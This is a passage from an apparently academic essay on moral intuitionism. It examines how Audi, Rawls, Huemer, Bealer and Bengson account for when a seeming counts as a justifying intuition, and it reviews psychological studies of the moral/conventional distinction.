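Besides finding it odd to believe something "because I understand it", Stratton-Lake objects to Audi that whatever justifies a belief must be suitably connected to its truth. Understanding has this connection when a proposition is true by virtue of its meaning, as "all vixens are female" is, because whoever understands the proposition grasps what makes it true. Ross's principles do not seem to be true by virtue of their meaning. Dabbagh argues that the meaning of "harm the innocent" does not guarantee a duty not to do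 it, and neither does the meaning of the word for such a duty. Stratton-Lake says that for these principles we need something that makes their truth more probable, and merely understanding them doesn't do that.

Stratton-Lake proposes that a proposition's seeming true provides the justification for believing it, but he still gives understanding a role. Suppose a surgeon implants a device in someone's brain that makes a proposition seem true to her, though she understands it no better than before. Stratton-Lake thinks she has no more reason to believe it than before. On this view, understanding is not itself evidence, but a seeming provides its usual justification only if understanding helps to explain it.

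Bedke also describes a competent dissenter, who has mastered the relevant concepts and still rejects an intuition. Stratton-Lake names Sidgwick and Moore, who showed no lack of understanding when they denied some of the duties that Ross affirmed. Audi can accept this, since he says that understanding need not compel belief and that people can rationally dispute self-evident propositions. But he then has to say that Sidgwick's understanding justified him in believing principles that Sidgwick carefully considered and rejected. If people who understand a question can still answer it either way, a thinker can't settle which answer is right by checking that she understands the question.

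Audi's 2018 paper also replies to the worry about evidence. According to Bedke, Audi holds that adequately understanding a self-evident proposition means directly apprehending what makes it true, in particular its concepts and the relations between them. This apprehension tends to produce an intuition, which is the kind of thing that can justify a belief.

The reply connects understanding with truth, but it makes adequate understanding harder to verify. Nobody can apprehend what makes a false proposition true, so someone who wonders whether she has adequately understood a principle has to wonder whether it is true, which is what she hoped her understanding would tell her. Audi must also say whether Sidgwick apprehended what makes the principle about promises true. If Sidgwick did, he rejected the principle despite apprehending what makes it true. If he didn't, he failed to understand it adequately,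 and Bedke's objection applies again.

### Rawls's seven conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American political philosopher Rawls sets seven conditions for considered judgments, none of which relies on a special kind of understanding. He wanted to find principles that would yield the same verdicts that competent people reach without them, so he needed to select the verdicts most likely to be correct.

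| Rawls's condition | What it excludes | Nearest idea in Ross or Audi |
|---|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Verdicts given out of fear | Ross's word "thoughtful", at most |
| The judge has nothing immediate and personal to gain | Verdicts bent by self-interest | Ross's word "thoughtful", at most |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Verdicts on invented or unfamiliar cases | Ross's everyday promises and debts |
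| The judge has examined the facts and heard all sides | Verdicts that could be right only by luck | Ross's demand that we study the situation fully |
| The judge feels certain | Guesses and confused verdicts | Audi's mark of firmness |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases at other times and places | Passing moods and evenly disputed questions | Ross's appeal to what we really think |
| The verdict does not come from consciously applying ethical principles | Verdicts that repeat a theory | Audi's marks "not inferred" and "held before theory" |

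The condition that conflicts be real excludes Switch, Footbridge and Transplant. Rawls wanted judgments on problems that people know and have had a chance to think about. This is a reasonable precaution, but it rules out cases that philosophers invent to separate considerations that usually occur together.

Rawls's last condition excludes only judgments reached by using ethical principles systematically, since a verdict derived from a principle can't be a fair test of it. A judge may still investigate at length, reflect on the effects of different decisions, and even apply a common-sense rule such as "promises ought to be kept". Rawls can therefore count a judgment as intuitive when Audi would count it as inferred.

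Rawls and Ross also differ over whether to place more confidence in particular verdicts or in general principles. Rawls's considered judgments are verdicts on particular conflicts, about which the judge feels certain. Ross calls such verdicts opinions. Ross thinks he knows that promises bind prima facie, but Rawls would treat that claim as a principle to test against the verdicts.

### Can "thoughtful" be defined without the answers?

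Ross says that he cannot prove his principles to readers who don't find them evident. "I can only ask them to reflect again", he writes, in the hope that they will come to agree. He does not say how they could tell that they had reflected enough, so agreeing with him could become the test of whether they had.

In defending Ross, Kaspar describes a demanding method in which inquirers examine their own moral thinking hundreds of times and check their intuitions against those of others. Ross reports that he genuinely tried to give up the view that promises bind independently of the good they do, and could not. Kaspar is responding to Robert Cowan, who accepts Ross's principles but doubts that we have enough reason to call them self-evident. Cowan thinks intuitionism is in no better position than Kantianism to claim knowledge, and Kaspar treats this as a sign that Cowan has not reflected extensively.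 But if someone's conclusion can count as a sign that he hasn't reflected enough, agreement among those who have is no longer independent evidence.

Rawls defines a competent judge by traits that help people find things out, rather than by the principles she accepts. He wants to support principles by showing that competent judges apply them intuitively, and the argument would be circular if he counted people as competent only when they accepted those principles. A competent judge is at least normally intelligent and knows both what an average person knows and the facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, stays open to changing her mind, and tries to allow for her own biases. She also understands other people's interests, from experience or by imagining them, and considers each with the care she would give to her own. Rawls objects to ideologies because they assign competence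 by race or class, which has no known connection with gaining knowledge.

A slaveholder in the American South could well have been thoughtful and well-educated in the ordinary sense, so Ross's phrase alone would let the slaveholder's conviction that slavery is permissible into the data. Rawls can exclude that conviction without assuming that slavery is wrong, because the slaveholder profited from his verdict, had not given the people he enslaved a fair chance to state their side, and did not weigh their interests as if they were his own.

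The slaveholder might answer that enslaved people were not among those whose side he had to hear. Rawls speaks of "all concerned", and someone has to decide who they are before the conditions can apply. The demand for equal care is not morally neutral either. A rational egoist could imagine everyone's interests as vividly as his own and still ask why this should determine what he has reason to do.

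## When does something's seeming true count as an intuition?

Ross, Audi and Rawls set conditions on the person who judges, such as being mature, understanding the question well, or having nothing to gain from the answer. Huemer requires much less. In *Moral Knowledge* he calls an intuition an "initial, intellectual appearance", a seeming that comes from thinking but not from inference. A moral intuition is one with evaluative content. His definition excludes the emotional seemings that some intuitionists want to include.

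Huemer's examples include these:

- Enjoyment is better than suffering.
- When one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third.
- Honesty, courage and benevolence are virtues.
- Nobody has a right to use force to stop a person from doing what he has a right to do.

Huemer also lists claims that he thinks are not intuitive, even for people who believe them. They are the claim about the Iraq war and the claims that the United States should privatise Social Security, its state pension system, and that abortion is wrong. He grants that these seem true to some people, but he thinks they seem true only because of other beliefs. For example, someone may think abortion is wrong because they believe a foetus is a person. If they gave up that belief, abortion might well stop seeming wrong to them. It is hard to find a belief that supports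 "enjoyment is better than suffering" in the same way.

These lists depend on how people usually come by such views, and a particular person may be an exception. Later in the chapter, Huemer himself imagines someone who reports an intuition that abortion is wrong. He suggests that this person compare it with their intuition about Judith Jarvis Thomson's case, in which a woman wakes up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use her kidneys for nine months. If it seems to them that the woman may disconnect herself, they have to ask whether abortion is different.

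### Thinking about a proposition without inferring it

Huemer describes an intuition as the way things seem before reasoning. He also says that we are justified in believing that nothing is both entirely red and entirely green because this seems obvious on reflection. These claims are compatible because a person can reflect on a proposition without inferring it from anything.

Bealer's *A Theory of the A Priori* (1999) gives the example of de Morgan's laws in logic, one of which says that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "either not A or not B". When someone first considers such a law, it often seems neither true nor false. She may need to think of an instance, such as that if Ann and Bob did not both come to dinner, at least one of them stayed away. After a moment, the law just seems true. Thinking of the instance helped her understand the law. If she had accepted it because a textbook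 proved it from other laws, she would have inferred it rather than intuited it.

Understanding a moral case also takes some thought. When readers of Transplant ask whether the healthy patient might be the future mother of Stalin, Huemer stipulates that she isn't. Readers have to keep such details in mind, but the details only settle which case they are judging. Their verdict is an intuition if killing the patient simply strikes them as wrong, but not if they infer it from a rule against killing.

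She may not be able to tell which of these happened, since people may make inferences unconsciously. Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, sets a standard that is easier to check. He says a person does not consciously base an intuition on another mental state, and he leaves open what unconscious processing is involved. Huemer's stricter definition also excludes seemings that depend on inferences she never noticed.

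### Phenomenal conservatism

Huemer thinks intuitions can justify beliefs because it is reasonable to assume that things are as they seem unless there are grounds for doubt. He calls this principle phenomenal conservatism and applies it to sight and memory as well as ethics. He also thinks that the more obvious something seems, the more justification we have for believing it.

Huemer argues that rejecting phenomenal conservatism is self-defeating. All judgments, he says, rest on how things seem to the person who makes them. An argument offers premises that seem true and seem to support a conclusion, so someone who argues against the principle relies on how her own premises seem to her. If appearances justified nothing, she would have no justification for her premises, and so none for rejecting the principle. Huemer concludes that rejecting it amounts to scepticism about everything, which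 he set aside at the start of his book.

Huemer's self-defeat argument works against a critic who thinks that appearances never justify beliefs, but it works less well against one who thinks that only some do. The second critic might hold that appearances need a reliable source, and that the appearances behind her own argument have one. Bengson describes three positions of this general kind. On the first, perceptual experiences and intuitions justify beliefs only if they are in fact a good guide to the truth. On the second, the thinker must already have reason to believe that they are. On the third, which Huemer holds, it is enough that the thinker has no reason to question them. His argument does not rule out the first two.

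His comparison with other sources of belief is more persuasive. If we needed positive reasons before trusting moral intuitions, we would seem to need them before trusting memory or sight too, and we could not give any without relying on some source of belief. Critics object that we can check whether a table is real by touching it, but can check an intuition only by using other intuitions. Huemer replies in *Moral Knowledge* that touch is itself a form of perception, and that he has never checked introspection by other means. People can also check whether a moral intuition fits their other intuitions and whether other people share it, and he says that many intuitions fail these tests. Such tests are probably weaker than touching the table, however. Sight and touch usually go wrong for different reasons, while two neighbours may share a moral intuition because they had the same upbringing.

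When intuitions conflict, Huemer weighs them on four grounds: strength, agreement, simplicity of content and openness to bias. Simplicity matters because simple content leaves less room for error. Strength can differ even between similar cases. If the side track in Switch held a pile of sand that would stop the trolley, instead of one person, everyone would turn the trolley, including people who refuse to turn it onto the person. The belief that one should turn it is therefore better justified in the sand case than in Switch.

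Huemer relies mainly on the strength of intuitions in his reply to nihilists, who think that nothing is good or bad. In one argument, nihilists claim that anything good would have to motivate every rational being, and that nothing could do that, so nothing is good. It follows that enjoyment is never better than excruciating pain. Huemer starts instead from the premise that enjoyment is at least sometimes better than excruciating pain, and concludes that one of the nihilist's premises must be false. Both arguments are valid, so to choose between them we have to ask whose premises are more obvious. Huemer finds the claim about pain far more obvious than any claim about what could motivate a rational being.

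He applies the same standard to principles and to verdicts on cases. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts this with Ross's view that only the principles can be known. Unlike Ross, Bealer leans toward verdicts on cases. In his earlier paper *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), he observes that philosophers standardly give intuitions about concrete cases much more weight than theoretical ones.

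An intuition can do well on all four of Huemer's grounds and still be false. For example, it seems obvious that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says they are. This principle is simple, most people would probably accept it at once, and it is hard to think of a bias that would favour it. But it leads to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "this sentence is false", which would then be true exactly when it is false.

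### Is a seeming more than an inclination to believe?

This principle about truth still seems true to Bealer, although he knows about the paradox and no longer believes the principle. Conversely, he believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, though the theorems themselves seem neither true nor false to him. A person can therefore have either the seeming or the belief without the other. Nimtz (2010) describes the first half of this argument as the standard objection to David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, who identified intuitions with beliefs. Bealer adds that a false appeal to authority can make someone believe almost anything, at least briefly, but that people's intuitions as a whole are more resistant.

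Bealer also distinguishes intuitions from guesses and hunches, but he treats a seeming as a basic kind of state and says little more about it. Bengson tries to say what is distinctive about it. A hope that it will rain doesn't represent the world as rainy. Beliefs and guesses do represent the world as being a certain way, but someone can believe that the square root of 2209 is 47 because she memorised it, without its striking her as true. Bengson thinks that vision and intuition present something to a person as being so. The experience can be vivid or hazy, and she doesn't choose to have it. It inclines her to believe what it presents and makes that belief seem reasonable to her.

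Some philosophers say they cannot find this state in themselves. Bengson quotes Williamson, who is aware of nothing intellectual beyond his conscious inclination to believe, and Sosa, who finds only a conscious thought of the proposition and an attraction to accepting it. The reviewer of Huemer's book, also an intuitionist, thinks "seems" has two senses. The moon can look bigger near the horizon to someone who has no inclination to believe it is. But when she says an arithmetic answer seems correct, she means that she is inclined to believe it, and she will take this back if she discovers a mistake.

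But people don't always take it back. The principle about truth still seems true to Bealer, and Transplant still seems wrong to consequentialists. The reviewer can answer that someone may still feel drawn to a claim she knows is false. To show that a seeming is more than an inclination to believe, Bengson needs a case where the seeming remains without the inclination. He imagines a professor who is convinced that everything is physical. It still seems to her that there could be a creature physically just like us but without consciousness, but she distrusts this intuition so much that she no longer feels tempted to believe it.

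Bengson admits that some people find it odd to say that something strikes them as true when they feel no inclination to believe it. He also argues that introspection cannot settle the question, because people may fail to recognise features of their own mental states. This is a fair reply to Williamson and Sosa, but it also makes it harder to rely on what Bengson's professor would find by introspection.

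The dispute affects how we tell intuitions from wishes. Bengson describes a scientist who has just read decisive evidence against his own theory. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he still feels drawn to it because he unconsciously wants it to be right. If an intuition were just an inclination to believe, he would have an intuition that his theory is true. Someone who defines intuitions as inclinations has to add a condition that excludes cases like this, and Bengson allows that there might be one.

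Another objection, for which Bengson cites Williamson and Herman Cappelen, is that philosophers use the word "intuition" for many different things. Bengson replies that he used examples to pick out the state he means. If that state exists and can justify beliefs, its name matters little to him.

### The telepathic guesser

If there are such states, we still need to explain why they are evidence. Bealer points out that people have also used astrology charts as evidence, and that doesn't make the charts evidence. He thinks that a basic source of evidence, one whose authority doesn't depend on other sources, needs a reliable tie to the truth. The tie might simply be a law of nature, so that whatever the source delivers is in fact true.

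To show that reliability isn't enough, Bealer imagines a creature that guesses about very difficult necessary truths. Far more intelligent beings on a distant planet have worked these truths out by ordinary reasoning. Whenever one of the questions comes up, they telepathically cause the creature to guess the right answer, and a law of nature ensures that this never fails. The creature knows nothing about these beings and could never work out the answers itself. Its guesses are perfectly reliable, but if it guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it has no more reason to believe the theorem than any other guesser has.

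Huemer can agree, because a guess isn't a seeming. But suppose the distant beings made the theorem seem true to the creature. Phenomenal conservatism then implies that the creature has some justification for believing the theorem, however little it understands. Stratton-Lake's example of the surgeon's brain implant suggests that this is too permissive.

Bealer concludes that the tie to the truth has to be necessary. On his view, modal reliabilism, something is a basic source of evidence if and only if, for cognitive conditions of some suitably high quality, necessarily, any theory that someone in those conditions built from the source's deliverances would correctly classify most of them as true or false. The creature's guesses don't qualify, because guessing itself has no connection with the truth. The creature could have been just as clever and attentive and still guessed wrong if the distant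 beings had not existed or had wanted to deceive it.

The definition allows individual intuitions to be false, since only most of the verdicts have to be correct. It also refers to ideal conditions, which Bealer thinks people come close to when they consider sufficiently elementary propositions. For philosophy in general, he says in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* that we may come close only by working together over generations, and may never come close enough. He therefore does not think a psychology experiment could refute the tie.

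Bealer thinks the tie exists because of what it is to understand a concept. He imagines a woman who starts using a word of her own, "multigon". She applies it to pentagons, octagons and other figures, but has never considered whether triangles are multigons. Suppose the word expresses a definite concept that she fully understands. If the concept covers all closed figures with straight sides, then when she considers the question with a clear head, she will have the intuition that a triangle can be a multigon. If it covers only those with five or more sides, she will have the opposite intuition. He thinks that if her intuitions went wrong, we should conclude that she wasn't thinking clearly or didn't fully grasp the concept.

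He calls this full grasp determinate possession. Many people have a concept in a weaker way, like the patient in a well-known example of Tyler Burge's who thinks that he could have arthritis in his thigh. Bealer's basic idea is that someone possesses a concept determinately when she understands it in a way that makes the following true:

- Correctness: suppose she could reach a verdict on what the concept is by putting her intuitions into a theory, and no improvement in her intelligence, attention or stock of other concepts would change that verdict. Then the verdict is true.
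- Completeness: if some claim about what the concept is is true, she could reach a stable verdict of this kind in its favour.

Bealer has to weaken completeness for concepts like water, since nobody could discover that water is H₂O just by thinking. He believes the central concepts of philosophy do not need this exception, and he includes goodness among the concepts that somebody could possess determinately.

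That leaves open whether we possess it determinately now. A Harvard course handout, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), objects that Bealer's argument comes close to the view that our intuitions about moral permissibility are evidence if and only if they are reliable, and reliable if and only if we fully understand permissibility. Someone who doubts her moral intuitions would learn little from this, because she would also doubt whether she fully understood permissibility. *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy* (Sarch 2010) argues that even if Bealer is right about what determinate possession is, it does not follow that we can answer philosophy's central questions by reflecting on our intuitions.

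Bealer offers tests that people could apply today. According to the companion handout, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007), he thinks we may discard a source of evidence if its results conflict within one person or between people, or if other sources contradict it. He argues that intuitions in general pass these tests. But the handout notes that moral intuitions may fail the test of agreement between people, which logical and mathematical intuitions pass easily.

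### When a wish or a prejudice makes something seem true

Peter Markie and Susanna Siegel have raised a problem for the view that something's seeming true is enough to justify believing it. A prospector may want gold so badly that a yellow pebble looks to him like a nugget. A woman who has decided for no good reason that her friend is angry may then see anger in his face. It is strange to say that the pebble's appearance gives the prospector a reason to believe it is gold, and stranger to say that the woman's unfounded belief can produce evidence for itself.

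The same can happen in ethics. A landlord may find it obviously fair that tenants should pay for repairs, and it may seem so because he would like it to be true. He hasn't inferred it from anything, so he seems to have an intuition by Huemer's definition. Prejudice can have the same effect if it influences how a case seems to someone without serving as a premise. Huemer accepts that a person's theories may influence her intuitions to some degree, as background beliefs influence perception, but he thinks the influence is limited, just as someone who doesn't believe in Bigfoot would still see him if he walked up.

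Huemer can reply that the landlord has some justification until he learns that his wish influenced his intuition. He makes this kind of argument in *Moral Knowledge* against the objection that two people could each claim to be justified by opposite intuitions about eating meat. If the sky looked red to someone, he says, she would have some justification for believing that it was red, and the same goes for someone with a real intuition about eating meat. The landlord's justification would be weak, because Huemer gives less weight to intuitions that are open to bias. Even so, the reply awkwardly implies that a landlord who never examines his motives keeps his justification, while a more honest one with the same intuition loses some of his by suspecting himself.

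The landlord may instead have no intuition and, like Bengson's scientist, merely feel drawn to a convenient conclusion. This is probably true of some landlords. But Bengson holds that intuitions can mislead, and he gives no reason to think that a wish could never make something really strike a person as true.

Other intuitionists would require the seeming to have the right source. Stratton-Lake's condition is that understanding must help to explain the seeming, so one that comes entirely from the landlord's wish fails. This correctly excludes it as an intuition, but the landlord may be unable to apply the condition to himself, since people tend not to notice when wishes of this kind influence them.

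A more radical response replaces seemings with apprehension, which is factive, meaning that a person can apprehend only what is true. We draw the same distinction in vision. Someone who learns that there was no apple on the table will say that she only seemed to see one. Huemer goes some way in this direction when he says, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that intuitions partly constitute our awareness of moral facts, so we don't have to infer the facts from them. An intuitionist could go further and count only apprehension as genuine intuition. Wishes and prejudices could then never produce a genuine intuition of something false, however clearly it seemed true.

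This makes the connection with truth as strong as it can be, but it doesn't give anyone a way to recognise the state. The slaveholder could have said he apprehended that slavery was just, and an abolitionist could have said she apprehended that it was unjust. We would have to know whether slavery is just before we could decide which of them was right about their own state of mind.

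## Must a genuine moral intuition appear necessary?

The slaveholder and the abolitionist might each look for a feature of the intuition itself that shows it is genuine. Bealer thinks the intuitions philosophers rely on have such a feature, because their content seems necessary as well as true. *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge* (Bealer 1996) contrasts these with what physicists call physical intuition. If floodwater washes away the ground under a house, we expect the house to fall. But it doesn't seem to us that it must fall, because it could stay where it is or even rise into the air. When we consider the claim that a proposition and its negation cannot both be true, however, it seems that this must be so.

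A single story can involve both kinds of intuition. Readers of Footbridge rely on a physical intuition when they accept that a large man's body would stop a trolley. They rely on the other kind when it strikes them that pushing him would be wrong, and this intuition meets Bealer's condition only if the wrongness seems necessary.

The condition also excludes much of common sense. In *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, his half of a 1992 symposium with P. F. Strawson, Bealer gives as examples the claims that it is risky to walk alone on unlit city streets and unwise to build houses in flood plains. Hardly anyone doubts these claims, but they depend on facts about crime and flooding that could have been different.

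### What would a moral "must" be like?

Bealer says he is unsure how to analyse "presents itself as necessary". He tentatively suggests that when someone intuits a proposition, it seems to her both true and necessarily true. This condition may be too strong. If the second seeming is itself an intuition, then the proposition must also seem to her necessarily necessary, and so on without end. A child who sees that two and two make four probably has no such thoughts. It may be enough that she can't make sense of the opposite when she tries to suppose it.

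Some moral propositions do seem hard to suppose false, such as Huemer's example "enjoyment is better than suffering." Someone who tries to suppose that agony is better than enjoyment, with everything else about agony unchanged, is likely to feel that she has lost track of what she was supposing. The diner who recoils from fried grubs, however, can easily imagine liking them, and he knows that other people do. If genuine moral intuitions always resembled the first case and mere reactions the second, Bealer's condition would be very useful.

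Verdicts on particular cases are harder to classify. Suppose a doctor really did kill a patient for his organs. The verdict that he acted wrongly is not a necessary truth, since he might have done something else that afternoon, or the patient might already have been dead. To find something necessary in the verdict, we have to recast it as "any act exactly like this would be wrong". Bealer treats cases about knowledge similarly. In one, a driver passes a field full of white poodles that look just like sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. By luck there is one, hidden among the poodles. As Bealer states it, the intuition is that there could be such a situation and that in it the driver would not know there was a sheep in the field.

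The recast verdict covers only cases that match in every relevant detail, so a reader has to know those details. Most people would say that the driver knows until they are told about the poodles. Bealer doesn't count this as a conflict of intuitions, because the two verdicts are about different cases.

Recasting a verdict makes the condition easier to meet but less useful. R. M. Hare observed that if St Francis was a good man, anyone exactly like him in all other respects would have to be good too. Nearly everyone accepts this about moral judgments in general. A slaveholder who found his own household just could therefore agree that any household exactly like it would have to be just. The diner could reason the same way once he has decided that nobody should eat grubs. In each case the necessity comes from a general rule of consistency, which a person can apply to any verdict, however he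 reached it. The condition excludes something only if the wrongness of the act seems necessary before he applies that rule, and it is doubtful that he could tell whether it did.

### Intuitions that don't seem necessary

Bealer himself doubts that moral intuitions meet the condition. In a note to *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, he says he has a vivid intuition that if he should never lie, then it is not the case that he should sometimes lie. This claim is nearly pure logic, and someone who sees nothing wrong with lying could accept it. He is less sure that people have rational intuitions about unconditional moral claims, such as that lying is wrong. He suggests that apparent conflicts among moral intuitions may be conflicts among other mental states, and that emotions and desires would help explain them. If moral intuitions did turn out to conflict, he would stop counting them as evidence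 but continue to count other intuitions.

Many convictions that people would call moral intuitions clearly depend on facts that could have been different. For example, it is wrong to kick dogs for fun, but Väyrynen (2021) points out in *Against Moral Contingentism* that dogs might have had shells like armadillos and not minded being kicked, in which case kicking them would not have been wrong. Bealer can say that such convictions combine a necessary principle, perhaps about causing pain, with an ordinary belief about dogs. He compares this to applied mathematics, which combines pure mathematics with measurements. This may explain why the conviction is true, but it doesn't describe what happens when someone sees a man kick a dog. The act immediately strikes her as wrong, and she doesn't seem to consult a principle.

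Shaffer (2007), in *Bealer on the Autonomy of Philosophical and Scientific Knowledge*, argues that even general claims in ethics are often contingent. Philosophers ask what an ideal agent would do, and Kantians, for example, say that a fully rational being would not lie. If such a claim held in every possible world, no further detail about the agent could make it false, but Shaffer thinks that further details often do. In his main example, which comes from the theory of knowledge, an agent with unlimited memory and computing power would believe whatever follows from her justified beliefs, unless she existed for only a picosecond. A defender of Bealer could write every such exception into the claim, but the claim might then seem less obvious, as Sidgwick's rule about promises did once he had added its many qualifications.

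Huemer and Audi avoid these difficulties because neither requires an intuition to appear necessary. A person can understand one of Audi's self-evident propositions without asking whether it could have been false. Bealer requires this appearance of necessity because philosophers want to know what things must be. Someone who asks what piety is, for example, isn't satisfied to learn which acts happened to be pious. This is a good reason to look for necessary principles in ethics, but it doesn't show that a verdict must appear necessary to be evidence for them.

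The fact that we can know something just by thinking doesn't make it necessary either. Bealer mentions Saul Kripke's example of the metal bar that once served as the standard metre. Whoever stipulated that its length would be called a metre knew without measuring that the bar was a metre long, though it could have been longer. Bealer concedes that his account would need adjusting if people have rational intuitions about such things.

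### Do basic moral truths hold in every possible world?

A moral principle could seem necessary without being so. Most philosophers have assumed that pure moral laws, which don't depend on any further facts, are metaphysically necessary, meaning they hold in every possible world. Kit Fine disagrees. In a summary quoted in the blog post *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, he traces necessity to three sources, "the identity of things, the natural order, and the normative order", and says that none of the resulting kinds of necessity reduces to another. Rosen (2006) illustrates that "must" can mean many things. A dropped apple must fall, and someone who has promised to meet a friend must go, but neither claim is about metaphysical necessity.

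In *What Is Normative Necessity* (2020), Rosen defines a truth as normatively necessary if it would have held no matter what the non-normative facts had been. He thinks the basic principles of ethics are normatively necessary but not metaphysically necessary, so there could be a world exactly like ours in every non-moral respect where different acts are wrong. In *Moral Supervenience* (2018), Hattiangadi argues that such worlds are possible because we can conceive of a moral truth, such as that suffering is bad, failing to hold while all the other facts stay the same.

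Väyrynen objects that this would make morality arbitrary. Suppose it is wrong to push the man off the bridge in our world but right in another, where Väyrynen has an exact counterpart called Wayne. Nothing about the man, the trolley or the five distinguishes the two situations. The usual arguments for and against pushing have no premise about which world the trolley is in, so they seem just as good or bad in either. It is then hard to see why Väyrynen should obey one law and Wayne the other. *Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality* raises another problem, for those who think moral facts are independent of our minds. If it is contingent both that persons are especially valuable and that there are any persons, it looks like a remarkable coincidence that the valuable things are among those that exist.

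These are serious objections, but defenders of contingent moral laws can accept that the most basic moral laws are somewhat arbitrary, as many philosophers do about the laws of physics. If they are right, "any act exactly like this would be wrong" is false when it covers every possible world, but true when it covers only worlds that share our moral laws. A person to whom the claim seems necessary probably can't tell by introspection which of these she means. Bealer's contrast would also be less sharp, because moral principles, like the expectation about the house, would hold only under certain laws. They could fail his condition and still be known by intuition.

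### Mill's reply to Whewell

Even if basic moral truths are necessary, a feeling of necessity might have some other cause. John Stuart Mill made this objection to William Whewell, who held that a necessary truth is one whose opposite we cannot distinctly conceive. Mill replied in *A System of Logic* (1843) that what people can conceive depends on their habits of mind. If someone has always found two things together and has never imagined them apart, she may become unable to separate them in thought.

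Mill supported this with examples from the history of science. People long refused to believe that anyone lived on the other side of the earth, because they couldn't conceive of people standing with their heads in the direction of our feet. Followers of Descartes rejected Newton's theory of gravity because they couldn't conceive of a body acting where it is not. Mill also cited Whewell himself, who wondered how anyone could conceive of chemical elements combining in anything but fixed proportions, only a few decades after John Dalton had established that they combine this way.

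Whewell answered that the opposite of a necessary truth is inconceivable only to someone whose ideas are distinct, and that distinct ideas can take centuries to develop. Bealer could add that people who denied the antipodes were relying on a physical intuition about falling, or were failing to imagine the alternative, which he distinguishes from having an intuition. Both replies are reasonable, but they are easier to give once we know that the antipodes exist. The people who found the antipodes impossible would not have described themselves as merely expecting things to fall.

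Mill makes a similar point about morals in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Englishmen thought it unnatural for women to hold power but were used to having a queen, which Mill says people in distant countries found almost incredible. If custom can make an arrangement seem unthinkable in one country and ordinary in another, a person's inability to conceive the opposite of a moral claim is weak evidence that the claim is necessary. Her inability is somewhat better evidence if she has seriously tried to conceive the opposite and knows people who live by it.

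### Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

Psychologists have hardly studied felt necessity. Bealer wrote in 1996 that, as far as he could determine, they had not tried to check whether their subjects were having intuitions in his sense, and he expected that doing so would be "delicate". Their closest test is the moral/conventional task, which Elliot Turiel and his colleagues developed to find out whether children distinguish morality from custom. The experimenter describes an act that breaks a rule and asks whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, if someone in authority allowed it, or if people in another country did it.

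Larry Nucci and Turiel (1978) watched preschool children and, when one misbehaved, asked a child who had seen the incident whether the act would have been all right if the school had no rule about it. In more than four fifths of cases, the answer matched the researchers' own classification of the incident as moral or conventional. Donna Weston and Turiel (1980) told children aged five to eleven about schools that permitted various acts. Most accepted that a school could let pupils take their clothes off in the playground, but not that it could let them hit each other. Turiel concluded that children treat harm and injustice as wrong whatever the rules are.

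If this pattern were general, the task would separate moral intuitions from the rules of etiquette that troubled Sidgwick. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) tested this with stories about offensive but harmless acts. They interviewed 360 richer and poorer adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, in twelve groups of 30. In one story a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her toilet with it. In another a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The interviewers asked whether anyone was harmed, whether the act should be stopped or punished, and whether it would be all right in a country where it was customary.

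Well-off students in Philadelphia mostly answered as Turiel would predict. According to Haidt's later account in *The Righteous Mind*, 73 per cent of them tolerated the act in the chicken story, and no other group had a majority that did. The poorer groups usually said that the harmless acts were wrong everywhere. Social class made more difference than city. Participants claimed to see a victim in 38 per cent of the answers, but Haidt reports that the differences between groups grew when he left out the participants who made this claim.

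Shaun Nichols (2002) found something similar with table manners. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. They judged this more serious than ordinary rudeness and were less willing to say it would be all right if the host allowed it. Disgust apparently made a rule of etiquette feel independent of the people who set it.

Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) suspected that studies of harm had produced such regular results because experimenters had asked mostly about harm on the playground, so they surveyed more than a thousand people online about cases involving adults. In one pair of stories, a ship's officer whips a sailor who was drunk on watch. Roughly half of the respondents thought this was all right on a ship 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and common, but very few thought so about a modern ship. In another pair, a sergeant physically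 abuses trainees to prepare them for combat. More than half accepted this if the Pentagon had approved it, compared with about a tenth if the Pentagon had forbidden it.

Paulo Sousa and other critics replied that some respondents may have thought the old whipping was a fair punishment, so that it harmed the sailor without wronging him. This is plausible, and it points to a weakness in the task. An authority's permission can also change what people expect, what they have agreed to and what the act means. The two whippings are not exactly alike, so a respondent could judge them differently and still believe that any act exactly like the modern one would have to be wrong.

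These experiments give intuitionists little reason to test an intuition by asking whether the act seems wrong regardless of convention. Disgust can pass this test, as the dinner guest shows, and so can reactions that come from custom, since how people grew up seems to affect which acts they regard as wrong everywhere. The test may still help someone who discovers that she would drop an objection as soon as the rule changed, because she then has some reason to think that she was only enforcing the rule.

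Felt independence from convention is also much weaker than felt necessity. To judge that hitting would be wrong even if her school allowed it, a child only has to imagine different school rules. Kicking dogs is wrong whatever the authorities say, but it would not be wrong if dogs had shells that protected them. The undermined house would also fall whatever the authorities said, though its fall isn't necessary either.

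## Does confidence show that an intuition is genuine?

Someone who sees a man kick a dog may have no opinion on whether this would be wrong in every possible world, but she is probably quite sure that it is wrong. Several intuitionists count something like sureness in an intuition's favour. They don't all mean the same thing by it, and four features are easy to confuse:

- Strength: how clearly a proposition seems true. This is what Huemer means when he calls some intuitions stronger than others.
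- Confidence: how sure a person is of what she believes. Rawls requires this when he asks that a judge feel certain. He calls the feeling "certitude" and keeps "certainty" for the relation between a claim and its evidence.
- Stability: whether she would give the same verdict next week, or after considering other cases first.
- Resistance to revision: how much it would take to change her mind. This is most of what Audi means by firmness.

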